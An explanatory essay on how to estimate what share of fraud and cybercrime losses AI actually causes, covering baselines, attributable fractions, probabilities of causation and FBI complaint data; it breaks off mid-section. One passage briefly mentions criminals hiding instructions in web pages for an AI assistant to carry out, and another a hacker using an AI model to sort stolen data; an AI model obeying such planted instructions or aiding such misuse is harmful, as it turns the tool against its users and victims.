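# Attributing real-world harms to AI: what fraud, insurance, police and incident data can show

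## What it means to say a loss happened because of AI

Criminals use artificial intelligence to write scam messages, imitate voices and faces, and look for weak points in software. Police forces, insurers, security companies and researchers keep records of the losses that follow, and some of those records now mention AI. It is harder to establish whether AI caused the losses, because criminals ran most of these types of fraud before AI and would presumably continue without it. Counting the harm caused by AI therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it.

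Suppose a retired man answers the phone and hears what sounds like his son, close to tears, saying that the police are holding him after a road accident. A second caller, claiming to be the son's lawyer, asks for $15,000 in cash for bail, and a courier collects it that afternoon. The son was at work all day, and the gang had taken half a minute of his speech from an online video and put it into a voice-cloning program, which can produce new sentences in the speaker's voice.

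To say that AI caused this family to lose $15,000, we would need to know at least three things. The first is whether the voice was a clone or a stranger crying on a bad phone line. The second is whether the father would have paid without a cloned voice. The "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble, is older than voice cloning and worked well enough that gangs kept using it. The third is whether the gang would have called this house without software that made the calls cheap. The family knows none of this, and the gang may not either.

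### Involved, helpful or necessary

People tend to confuse three claims about AI's role in a loss. The weakest is that AI was involved, meaning that somebody used it somewhere in the offence, whether or not it changed the outcome. If the gang used a human mimic on the phone and a chatbot only to fix the grammar of a follow-up text message, AI was involved, but the father would have lost the same money without it. A complaint form or a forensic examination can sometimes establish involvement, but usually nothing more.

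AI helped if it made the offence cheaper, quicker or more convincing. In the invented case it almost certainly did, because the gang didn't have to find someone who sounds like the son. But AI can help without being necessary. The father was frightened and in a hurry, so he might also have paid a person who did a mediocre impression of his son.

The claim that matters for counting harm is that the loss would not have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI in a single phone call. The claim can also be partly true. If a human mimic would have got $5,000 out of the father before he grew suspicious, then AI accounts for $10,000 of the $15,000.

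Whether AI caused one family's loss is a different question from whether it raised total losses. Suppose the father would have hung up on a human mimic, so his loss did depend on AI. Without AI, the gang would have dialled the next number and might have taken $15,000 from someone else by the evening. In that case, total losses would be the same with or without AI, and only the victim would differ. AI may also have caused the father's loss even if the imitated voice made no difference. Perhaps he would have believed any caller, but the gang reached his number only because software let it make ten times as many calls. His testimony ("I'd have fallen for anyone") would then be true, but it would not be evidence against AI having caused the loss.

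### Without AI, but with what instead?

Whether AI caused a loss depends on the baseline, the specific alternative to which AI is compared. In a fraud where a gang uses AI to clone a son's voice, for example, the baseline could be no AI at all, in which case the gang would have needed a mimic or a story that required no familiar voice. If the baseline is a human accomplice who is good at imitating voices, the software may have saved the gang only a wage. If it is an older program or an open model (one whose files anyone can download and run), the newest commercial product may have added nothing, because last year's free tool would have cloned the voice well enough. AI can therefore have caused the loss even if this particular AI product did not.

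*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that human-uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with AI than without it, typically compare a model's output with the results of an internet search. This baseline makes more sense for know-how than for a cloned voice.

The difference is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk relative to a chosen baseline rather than the total risk. The term is older than the AI debate, and transport and nuclear energy regulators have long used versions of the idea. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues did much to popularise it in AI with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which examined what extra risk openly released foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models on which others build applications) bring compared with existing technology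 or closed models. They proposed that anyone claiming a misuse risk should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of the added risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked against these criteria, on misuses ranging from spear-phishing to voice-cloning scams, were incomplete.

Their best example is fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, so some of the harm existed before AI. In their view, open image models still added a lot, because anyone could now adapt one to a specific person and share it with people who had no editing skill. By the same test, a language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. Later writers have kept the test, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most current evaluations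 still do not systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

The choice of baseline becomes contentious once the baseline includes AI. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, for instance a world with only 2023-level technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, every new model can look harmless while total harm rises. Hypothetically, if each of five successive voice-cloning programs raised losses by 4% over the one before, each increase would look small, but losses would rise by more than a fifth overall.

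*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks from AI developers refer in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, which could let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator with that argument. The term "marginal risk" is also used inconsistently. Williams and colleagues count an earlier state of the world as one possible baseline for marginal risk, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats fixed historical standards and marginal risk assessment as two different approaches.

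To judge whether losses happened because criminals had AI, we have to compare them with the losses in a world where criminals didn't have it. The post-AI baseline, which assumes that other AI tools are already available, is useful for a developer deciding whether to release one more model. If equally good tools are already free, withholding the model may change very little.

We can no longer observe a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates each scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case histories and expert judgement, and then adds AI. That order seems right, but the no-AI estimate for this year rests on how often such crimes happened some years ago, and crime would have changed since then even without AI.

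### How AI can raise losses

Suppose the gang in the invented case used to make 1,000 calls a month by hand, one call in a hundred ended in a payment, and the average payment was $10,000. The gang would take $100,000 a month. AI could raise that by letting the gang make 3,000 calls, by making the voice convincing enough that two calls in a hundred succeed, or by helping it pick richer families and ask for $15,000. These effects multiply, so all three together would raise the total to $900,000 a month.

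*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, breaks down losses from cybercrime as a whole in much the same way. For each type of crime, the loss is the number of potential victims, times the share victimised, times the average cost. AI could raise the share victimised by automating targeting. It could raise the average cost by helping intruders find valuable files faster, and the study cites a case in which a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to sort stolen data by its intelligence value.

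The remaining route is that AI makes new kinds of offender or crime possible. Someone who could never have written malicious software might now manage it with AI. Criminals can also attack the AI itself, for example by hiding instructions in a web page for an AI assistant to read and carry out. For these attacks, the comparison is easy in principle because the crime has no earlier version.

More attempts and a higher success rate both produce more victims, so a list of victims alone isn't enough to tell which caused an increase. That also requires the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Here, that is the total number of calls, including the 98 or 99 in 100 where the person hung up, which hardly anyone reports. More attempts may also lower the success rate, since people who get three times as many fake calls may learn to distrust them.

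The size of the losses matters too, and percentages are a poor guide to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make this point in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), where they note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The same applies to fraud. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), Americans reported losing a little over $5 million in 2025 to "distress scams" like the one in the invented case. Reported losses to investment fraud that year were $8.6 billion. If AI doubled losses to distress scams and raised losses to investment fraud by 1%, the added losses from investment fraud would be about seventeen times as large, or more if victims of investment fraud report less often.

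### Substitution and defence

But offenders also use AI for crimes they would otherwise have committed by other means. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI was mostly replacing copied code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely for people who already had the skills. Beginners gained little from it compared with ready-made scripts. The researchers found bigger changes in bots, mass-produced approach emails and some romance scams. A survey of those coders would show a lot of AI use, but this evidence suggests that their use of AI has led to little extra crime.

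AI can also replace people. Gangs in Southeast Asia run online fraud from compounds staffed by trafficked workers, and the UN estimated in 2023 that around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be trapped in this work. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that cheap AI could reduce demand for these workers, or increase it by making each of them more productive. If a scam victim loses the same amount to a chatbot as to a trafficked worker, the loss figures will show no change, even though the change for the worker is enormous.

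AI can still increase losses when it replaces human work, because a gang that saves on wages can spend the savings on more calls. Whether it does depends on what was limiting it before. Hughes and colleagues think that for many criminal businesses the obstacle to growth is logistical work, such as administration and turning the proceeds into usable money. If the invented gang has three couriers, it can collect only so many envelopes of cash in an afternoon, however many voices it can clone. If its problem was finding convincing callers, cloning removes that limit and losses go up.

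Defenders have AI too. Banks can use it to spot strange transfers, and email providers can use it to catch phishing. A comparison with a world "without AI" must therefore also specify whether only criminals lose it or everybody does. AI uplift is the extra harm that offenders do with AI compared with a stated baseline. The net effect is that extra harm minus the harm that defenders' AI prevents. Loss totals reflect both, so flat losses don't prove that AI gives criminals no advantage, because defenders' AI may have offset a large uplift.

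Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, but they doubt that the benefit would spread evenly. Large companies and rich countries buy most of the defences, and small firms, hospitals and poorer countries could end up worse off while the average improves. The researchers also count organisations' spending on prevention as damage, and it makes up about $100 billion of their total of roughly $500 billion a year. By that measure, a bank that halves its fraud losses by doubling its security budget has not necessarily reduced the damage.

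### Who needs the answer

AI developers need to know whether their models caused a loss because several of them have promised stronger safeguards if their models could cause damage above a set amount, and damage that only coincided with a model's use shouldn't count towards that amount. The comparison with other available models is at least relevant to them. Police need something closer to the no-AI comparison, to tell whether shutting down a voice-cloning service would stop the frauds or the gangs would go back to using human mimics. An insurer can mostly set next year's prices without knowing the cause, as long as it can predict the losses. It needs to know the cause when a policy covers or excludes AI-related losses by name, or when it has to guess whether a rise in losses will continue.

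Legislators have already had to put this into words. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute". It excludes information from a model if people could get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline is therefore what people could find before AI, since a rival's chatbot does not count as another source. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers harm "caused or materially enabled" through a developer's use, storage or release of a model, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Both standards are closer to "AI helped" than to "the loss would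 not have occurred without AI". A court could find that a cloned voice materially enabled the $15,000 fraud without deciding whether a human mimic would have succeeded.

### Where the $15,000 might turn up

If the family reports the call to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's online reporting service, it becomes one of about a million complaints that year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) uses "AI Related" as a descriptor in addition to the type of crime. Losses in complaints with that descriptor came to $893 million, but its use depends on victims having noticed and mentioned AI. If the family has insurance against fraud, there may be a claim file, written to settle whether the policy pays. A security firm or an AI company might detect the gang's activity, such as an account that clones voices in bulk, and publish a report on it.

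A newspaper story could bring the case into an AI incident database, a public collection of reported harms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these databases may favour the events that attract the most attention over the most likely or most severe ones. The gang may have asked about cloning software on a criminal forum, where researchers collect the posts. National loss totals and victim surveys can include the $15,000 without showing how the gang stole it. Uplift experiments involve no stolen money, but the researchers choose the baseline in advance, which nobody can do for a real crime. If the police catch the gang, the case file may include messages showing how the gang worked and how much it took before it had the software, which most of the other records lack.

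## How to calculate the share of losses that AI caused

Once we have chosen a baseline, the arithmetic starts with two totals. L1 is what victims actually lost over some period, with AI in criminals' hands. L0 is what they would have lost over the same period in the baseline world. The excess loss is L1 − L0, and the attributable fraction, a term from epidemiology (the study of what causes disease in populations), is that excess as a share of the real total:

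attributable fraction = (L1 − L0) / L1

The invented gang could take $100,000 a month without AI and $900,000 with it, so the excess would be $800,000 a month and the attributable fraction 89%. For a real gang, every method of calculating the fraction has to estimate L0, the losses without AI, directly or through another quantity.

### Attempts, success and loss per success

One way to estimate L0 is to estimate how much AI changed each of the three factors that determine the gang's takings: the number of calls, the success rate and the average payment. Suppose AI helps the gang only modestly, raising its calls from 1,000 to 1,200 a month and its success rate from 1% to 1.1%, while the average payment stays at $10,000. Since 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, the monthly takings rise from $100,000 to $132,000, and the $32,000 increase is 24% of the new total.

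The 32% and the 24% are easy to confuse because they are shares of different totals. Losses rose by 32% of the old total, and AI accounts for 24% of the losses that victims now report. The gap between the two figures widens as the effect grows. If losses triple, they have risen by 200% and the attributable fraction is 67%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates losses with and without AI for nine kinds of cyberattack, using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts. With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the no-AI baseline in seven scenarios and below it in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. When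 losses fall, the attributable fraction is negative (a drop from $100 to $90 gives −11%). The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which by itself lowers the average. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, they expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, so the two negative results are weak evidence that AI reduces losses.

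The factors can also change together, so it can be a mistake to change one and hold the others fixed when multiplying them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models AI as drawing less skilled newcomers towards the hardest targets, where most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than the old ones did. Suppose the success rate of the gang's 1,000 old calls rises from 1% to 1.1%, and beginners make 200 extra calls that succeed 0.5% of the time. That makes 12 payments from 1,200 calls, which is still 1%. Anyone who looked only at the average success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made nobody's calls more convincing.

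### A formula for records that mention AI

Fraud records rarely count attempts, but some of them mark the cases that involved AI. For these, epidemiology has a formula based on cases:

attributable share = (share of losses involving AI) × (RR − 1) / RR

The relative risk (RR) is the harm rate with AI divided by the rate without it, other things equal. If RR is 1.5, offenders with AI cause three losses for every two they would have caused without it, so one in three of the losses involving AI is extra, since (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 1/3.

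The formula needs a harm rate that includes the effect of any extra attempts due to AI, such as harm per gang per month. For the gang with 1,200 calls, RR per gang per month is 1.32, and the formula gives the correct share, 24%. RR per call is 1.1, which gives only 9%. An experiment on how often people fall for AI-written messages estimates RR per message, so putting its result straight into the formula leaves out the extra messages that AI made possible.

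Complaints with the "AI Related" label, which IC3 uses only for tracking, account for $893 million, or 4.3%, of the $20.877 billion in losses in the FBI report for 2025. The table applies the formula to this share for several values of RR, then repeats the calculation assuming that AI was actually involved in half of all losses. The RR of 1.5 is only an illustration, and 4.5 comes from industry research.

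| Relative risk | AI involved only in the tagged 4.3% | AI involved in half of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.5 | $298 million | $3.5 billion |
| 4.5 | $695 million | $8.1 billion |
| Upper limit (no loss possible without AI) | $893 million | $10.4 billion |

An RR of 1 means criminals who used AI would have taken the same money without it. Above that, the estimate depends most on the share of losses involving AI. Raising RR from 1.5 to 4.5 multiplies the estimate by 2.3, and the losses attributed to AI in the tagged complaints can't exceed $893 million at any RR. Raising the share involving AI from the tagged share to half multiplies the estimate by nearly 12. Half is a guess, but not an absurd one, since a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a message. RR matters as much only when it is close to 1, since raising it from 1.05 to 1.5 multiplies the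 estimate by seven.

However, the two inputs are unlikely to be independent. The untagged cases probably include many where AI did something minor, like fixing the grammar. Suppose RR is 4.5 for the tagged losses and 1.05 for the untagged ones that bring the AI-involved total up to half of all losses. The estimate then falls from $8.1 billion to about $1.1 billion.

The share of losses attributed to AI also depends on how widely we define AI. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that an attributable fraction grows as the definition of the exposure widens, provided that the newly included people have some added risk. In her extreme example, counting "over 15 years old" as a risk factor for breast cancer gives a fraction of 100%. If machine translation and spell-checkers count as AI, nearly every online fraud involves AI, and we can learn very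 little about voice clones or chatbots from an estimate of AI's share.

### Where the relative risk comes from

An RR taken from the complaints themselves may be misleading, because the type of fraud may be a confounder, something other than AI that affects both the use of AI and the losses. The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-tagged complaints and about $20,000 in the others, which would give an RR of 2. But complaints of investment fraud averaged about $118,500. If scammers who run investment frauds are more likely to use AI, or their victims are more likely to mention it, the tagged average would be higher even if AI added nothing to the losses.

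We can work out the size of the error in an invented example where we know the truth. Organised gangs and amateurs each make 1,000 calls. The gangs use AI for 800 of theirs and the amateurs for 200. AI raises the success rate by half for both groups, from 2% to 3% for the gangs and from 1% to 1.5% for the amateurs. The calls produce 39 payments. Without AI they would have produced 30, so the true attributable fraction is 9/39, or 23%.

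The case-based formula gives the right answer if we know that RR is 1.5, because 27 of the 39 payments involved AI and a third of 27 is 9. An analyst who didn't know about the two kinds of gang would see 27 successes in 1,000 calls with AI and 12 in 1,000 without it, estimate RR as 2.25, and get 38% from the formula.

Another common formula, which epidemiologists call Levin's, uses the share of all attempts that involved AI (p) where the case-based formula uses the share of losses:

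attributable share = p(RR − 1) / [p(RR − 1) + 1]

According to *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, the formula that uses p, the share of the population that is exposed, is guaranteed to be valid only when there is no confounding, and putting adjusted relative risks into it causes problems. In the example, half of all calls used AI (p = 0.5), so the correct relative risk of 1.5 gives 20%, which is too low. The case-based formula is also better for fraud because hardly anyone knows p.

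Even a correct fraction can be a poor guide to how much harm anyone could prevent. Levine argues that the fraction has a practical meaning only if we can name an intervention that would remove the extra risk without changing anything else. Her main example is obesity. Persuading people to eat differently and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity, but they would affect death rates differently. Similarly, closing one voice-cloning service would leave criminals with different tools than tightening safeguards at every commercial AI company would. Neither measure would recreate the world without AI, so neither would remove the whole $298 million, even if that figure were right.

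### Losses that AI only brought forward

AI can also make a loss happen sooner. So far, such a loss has counted as excess only if it would not have happened by the end of the period without AI.

Suppose a gang buys a list of phone numbers, works through it once and then stops. Without AI, 18 people would have paid by the end of December and six more in the spring. With AI, the gang gets through the list faster, and all 24 have paid by the end of December. The excess for the year is six victims out of 24, so the attributable fraction is 25%. But AI affected all 24, because each of them would have kept their money longer without it.

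Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, separated these two counts. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played a causal part, even if it only made the case happen earlier. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes the exposure as necessary for the disease to occur when it did in an etiologic case, and necessary for it to occur at all in an excess case. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but many etiologic cases may not be excess cases.

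The phone-list example uses numbers from Greenland and Robins, who applied them to leukaemia rather than fraud. They imagined 24 cases over 20 years among soldiers exposed to radiation from a weapons test, where 18 would have been expected. If radiation brought everybody's leukaemia forward by five years, the excess fraction is 25% and the etiologic fraction is 100%. If it caused six new cases and did nothing to the other 18, both fractions are 25%. The observed data are the same either way, so a larger study couldn't tell the two apart. That requires knowing how radiation causes the disease or, in our case, how the gang worked.

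The case-based formula can estimate only the excess fraction, which is usually the one we want for totals of stolen money, because losing $15,000 in December is nearly the same harm as losing it the following March. However, the excess fraction depends on the period studied. Over two years, it is zero for the phone-list gang, because all 24 people would have paid by then without AI. If AI had instead created six new victims, it would still be 25%. A study that covers a single year soon after a tool spreads may therefore count losses that AI only made happen sooner as extra losses.

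Speed can also create real excess losses. If the police would have arrested the gang in January anyway, the gang would not have reached the last six people on the list before the arrest without AI, and those six would never have paid.

Greenland and Robins were worried about compensation. A bill at the time would have paid a claimant in full only if the probability that radiation had induced the disease was above 50%. If the 25% excess fraction were used as that probability, none of the 24 soldiers would get anything, even though radiation harmed all of them in the first version.

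### Whether one success needed AI

An attributable fraction describes a group of losses. For a single loss, the corresponding quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the scam would have failed without AI, given that the offender used AI and the scam succeeded. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out what can be learned about this probability from data. Even a perfect randomised trial usually gives a range rather than a single value.

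Say that a scam succeeds with 3% of people when the caller uses AI and 2% when the caller doesn't. If there is no confounding, the bounds are:

- lowest possible value: (3% − 2%) / 3% = 33%
- highest possible value: the smaller of 3% and 98% (the failure rate without AI), divided by 3%, which is 100%

The range is so wide because a trial can test each person with AI or without it, but not both at once. For example, out of 1,000 people, 30 might pay a caller who uses an AI-cloned voice, and 20 might pay a human mimic. If all 20 are among the 30, then ten of the 30 successes needed AI, which is 33%. If the two groups don't overlap, every success needed AI, because the 30 who pay would all have hung up on the mimic. The 20 who would have believed the mimic notice something odd about the cloned voice and hang up. The trial result is the same in both cases.

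The lower figure is exact if AI never puts off anyone who would otherwise have paid, an assumption that epidemiologists call "no prevention". That is too strong for fraud, as some people surely get suspicious of a strange voice or an email with too much personal detail. But it is also hard to believe that AI puts off everyone who would have fallen for the old version. If it put off two of the 20, then 12 of the 30 successes needed AI, or 40%. The true figure is probably much nearer to 33% than to 100%, but that judgement comes from what we know about people and scams, because the trial can't show how many people AI put off.

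The lower bound is the same (RR − 1)/RR as in the case-based formula, and it passes 50% when RR passes 2. Some courts use that threshold as a test. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required a doubling of the risk to prove that implants had caused a particular woman's cancer. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". If there is no confounding, an RR above 2 shows that the probability of necessity is above one half, but an RR of 1.5 doesn't show that it is below one half, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

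Splitting people into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are old and half are young. AI raises the success rate from 2% to 5% among the old but lowers it from 2% to 1% among the young, so the overall rates are still 3% with AI and 2% without. Of the 25 old people who pay when AI is used, at least 15 would not have paid without it. AI was therefore necessary for at least 15 of all 30 successes, which raises the lower bound from 33% to 50%. The gain can be modest in practice. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which splitting lowered the upper bound on a related quantity, the probability that a cause was both necessary and sufficient, from 0.237 to 0.168 but left the lower bound at zero.

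Combining a trial with everyday records can show more than the trial alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented figures for a drug that may have killed a patient. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, and a simple calculation from these rates gives a 12.5% chance that the drug caused the death. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Because non-users are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients, the same as the trial's death rate without the drug. The non-users who died therefore account for everyone who would have died without the drug, so the drug killed every user who died, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

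To do the same for fraud, we would need a trial and a count of ordinary scam calls to the same kind of people, with and without AI, including the failed calls that complaint records leave out.

### When the shares add up to more than 100%

Frauds rarely depend on AI alone. Suppose the gang also buys stolen personal data to learn which families have a son who drives. It would make $20,000 a month without the data or the cloned voice, $30,000 with only the voice, and $40,000 with only the data. It makes $100,000 with both.

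If we remove only AI, the takings fall to $40,000, so AI's attributable fraction is 60%. If we remove only the data, they fall to $30,000, so the data's fraction is 70%. The two fractions add up to 130%, although removing both causes would cut the takings by only 80%, because much of the money depended on both and counts in full for each. Greenland and Robins describe the same overlap for lung cancer among smokers who worked with asbestos, and note that if each responsible party paid its full fraction, the victim could receive more than the total loss.

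Averaging methods split the overlap. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, build on a proposal that Eide and Gefeller made in 1995: remove the causes one after another, note how much each removal takes away, do this in every possible order, and average. For the gang, there are two orders:

- AI first: removing AI takes away $60,000, and then removing the data takes away $20,000.
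- Data first: removing the data takes away $70,000, and then removing AI takes away $10,000.

AI's average share is $35,000 and the data's is $45,000, which add up to the $80,000 that the two caused together. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of causes. Ferguson and his co-authors studied ten risk factors for stroke, which can be arranged in over 3.6 million orders, so they sampled orders at random. They also stress that removing one cause can change another, as a better diet lowers blood pressure. A gang that uses AI to sort its stolen data might get less out of the data without the AI, and a calculation that treats the two as separate would miss this.

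This average is a case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Murray and colleagues used it to divide the increase in cyber losses among their four factors. Because the factors multiply, the researchers used logarithms, which make each factor's credit depend only on how much it grew. In the example with 20% more calls and 10% more success, the calls would get 66% of the credit. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across their nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest.

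The even split is still a choice. Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that no single division of jointly produced effects is correct, even if we know exactly what would have happened in every case. The Shapley value is one reasonable division among many. Weitze proposes reporting the smallest and largest share that could be attributed to each cause. For the gang, AI's share would range from $10,000 to $60,000, and the stolen data's from $20,000 to $70,000. Another option is to report the overlap as a separate item. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does something like this with "causal pie weights", which give each combination of causes its own slice and sum to exactly 100%. For the gang's $100,000, that would mean roughly 10% for AI alone, 20% for the data alone, 50% for the two together and 20% for neither.

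Weitze also warns against using any of these shares to make decisions when the effect of the decision itself can be calculated. If the police can take away the gang's voice-cloning software but not its stolen data, the gang's takings will fall by $60,000 a month, so the police should use that figure instead of the $35,000 that the averaging method assigns to AI.

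## Fraud complaints and other reports to the authorities

To use the formula for records that mention AI, we need the share of losses that involved AI, and complaints to the authorities are the obvious place to look for it. In the United States, these go mainly to the FBI's IC3, whose 2025 figures include an official AI count for the first time. The $893 million in AI-related losses comes from 22,364 complaints. Both numbers depend on what victims write when they complain, as we can see by following the father from the invented bail call.

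### How a complaint gets its AI label

The father describes the call in his own words and says how much he lost and how he paid. According to the FBI, analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply a crime type and an adjusted loss. Each complaint has only one crime type, and his would be "Confidence/Romance", which includes grandparent scams as well as fake love affairs. Once a complaint has a crime type, it can also have the descriptor "AI Related", which means only that the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence.

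According to Shadow AI Watch, a website about companies' AI risks, the FBI told the technology news site The Register in April 2026 that it identifies AI-related complaints from complainants' statements and the keywords they use. The FBI added that the true number could be higher. If the father writes "they cloned my son's voice with AI", his complaint should count, and the definition doesn't require anyone to check whether he is right. If he writes "it was my son, I'd swear to it", his complaint contains no keyword, although that sentence is better evidence of a good clone.

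The 22,364 complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints IC3 received in 2025. The table lists the main crime types, with average losses calculated from the FBI's totals. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send them money.

| Crime type | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
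|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Tech support fraud | $19.5 million | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Confidence/romance | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Employment fraud | $12.6 million | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,600 |
| All complaints | $893.3 million | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,300 |

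Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Only a tiny part comes from "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice begs for help, though people tend to think of these first. The FBI puts losses from distress calls at about $5 million, but its wording leaves it unclear whether that figure covers all such calls or only those where the victim mentioned AI.

The AI rows in the breakdown add up to only 13,496 complaints, so about 40% of the complaints with the AI label, worth $95 million, have no listed crime type. About a quarter of all complaints also have none. The 63 copyright and counterfeiting complaints that mention AI account for 38% of that category's losses, but they may have little to do with criminals using AI. Some could be from people who think an AI company copied their work.

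Dollar totals also understate harms that cost victims little money. Extortion and harassment make up 11% of the complaints that mention AI but only 0.5% of the losses. The 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI have a recorded loss of zero. The FBI says its ransomware figures normally exclude lost business, staff time and repairs, and that some victims report no amount.

### Missed AI and mistaken AI

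Fraud victims can't report AI that they don't notice. The FBI thinks scammers use AI for tasks such as writing official-sounding emails, scripting romances and holding thousands of different investment conversations at once. A strange pause in a phone call or a mouth that doesn't match the words might make a victim suspicious, but a well-written message looks like any other. Complaints that mention AI therefore probably overrepresent fake voices and videos and underrepresent chatbots.

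Victims can also report AI when none was involved. Someone who invested in a fake "AI trading robot" will naturally mention AI in their complaint, even if a person wrote every message and the robot never existed. A victim who can't believe that an ordinary impersonator fooled them may decide afterwards that it must have been a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video). News coverage makes that explanation come to mind more easily.

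Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect medical tests, and the same arithmetic applies:

share of complaints mentioning AI = (a × s) + ((1 − a) × f)

Here, a is the share of complaints where AI was involved, s is the share of those victims who mention it, and f is the share of all other victims who mention AI anyway. The left-hand side is 2.2%. If one victim in five mentions AI when it was involved, and one in a hundred mentions it when it wasn't, then AI was involved in about 6% of complaints, and more than 40% of the complaints that mention AI are mistaken. If only one victim in 20 mentions AI when it was involved, and mistaken mentions stay at one in a hundred, then AI was involved in about 30%. Both of these cases are believable. If 2.2% of victims would mention AI even when it wasn't involved, the FBI's count would be consistent with no AI involvement at all, which is absurd.

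Most complaints probably don't involve a victim who has noticed AI, so even a small rate of mistaken mentions among them produces thousands of false labels. The FBI could narrow the range by drawing a few hundred complaints at random, with and without the label, and having investigators check them against saved messages, call recordings and any evidence the police have seized. That would give rough values for s and f, at least for the complaints where enough evidence survives.

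### Why $893 million is not a floor

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also reports that the figure could be an understatement. The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of over $8 billion, and takes the gap to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

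The gap between reported AI-related losses and total investment fraud losses doesn't show that victims fail to recognise AI, since it would be the same if every victim were perfectly informed and AI had played a part in 7% of the losses. Victims probably do miss some uses of AI, because AI-written text is hard to recognise, but the size of investment fraud isn't evidence of this. Shadow AI Watch makes the same mistake about business email compromise, treating the difference between $30 million in reported AI-related losses and $3 billion in total losses as a sign of significant under-reporting of AI.

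Even if AI was involved in far more losses than the FBI counted, the losses it caused could be lower than the FBI's figure. Suppose AI was involved in $3 billion of the 2025 losses, rather than the official $893 million, and the relative risk was 1.1. The formula then gives about $273 million in extra losses, less than a third of the official figure. The $893 million would be a minimum for the losses AI caused only if criminals couldn't have caused nearly all of the labelled losses without AI, or if unlabelled losses made up the difference.

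The count can't show a trend yet either, because IC3 didn't track the category in 2024, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out. The Dallas Morning News (2026) nonetheless wrote that, according to the FBI's report, AI-related losses are small but rising. A comparison will be possible next year, but it will need care. If people read more about deepfakes in 2026 than in 2025, more of them will use the word in their complaints, even if scammers' behavior hasn't changed.

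### Do frauds that mention AI cost more?

The average loss is about twice as high in complaints that mention AI as in the rest, but the type of fraud is related to both the size of the loss and whether a complaint mentions AI. We can use the breakdown by crime type to see how much of the difference the type of fraud explains.

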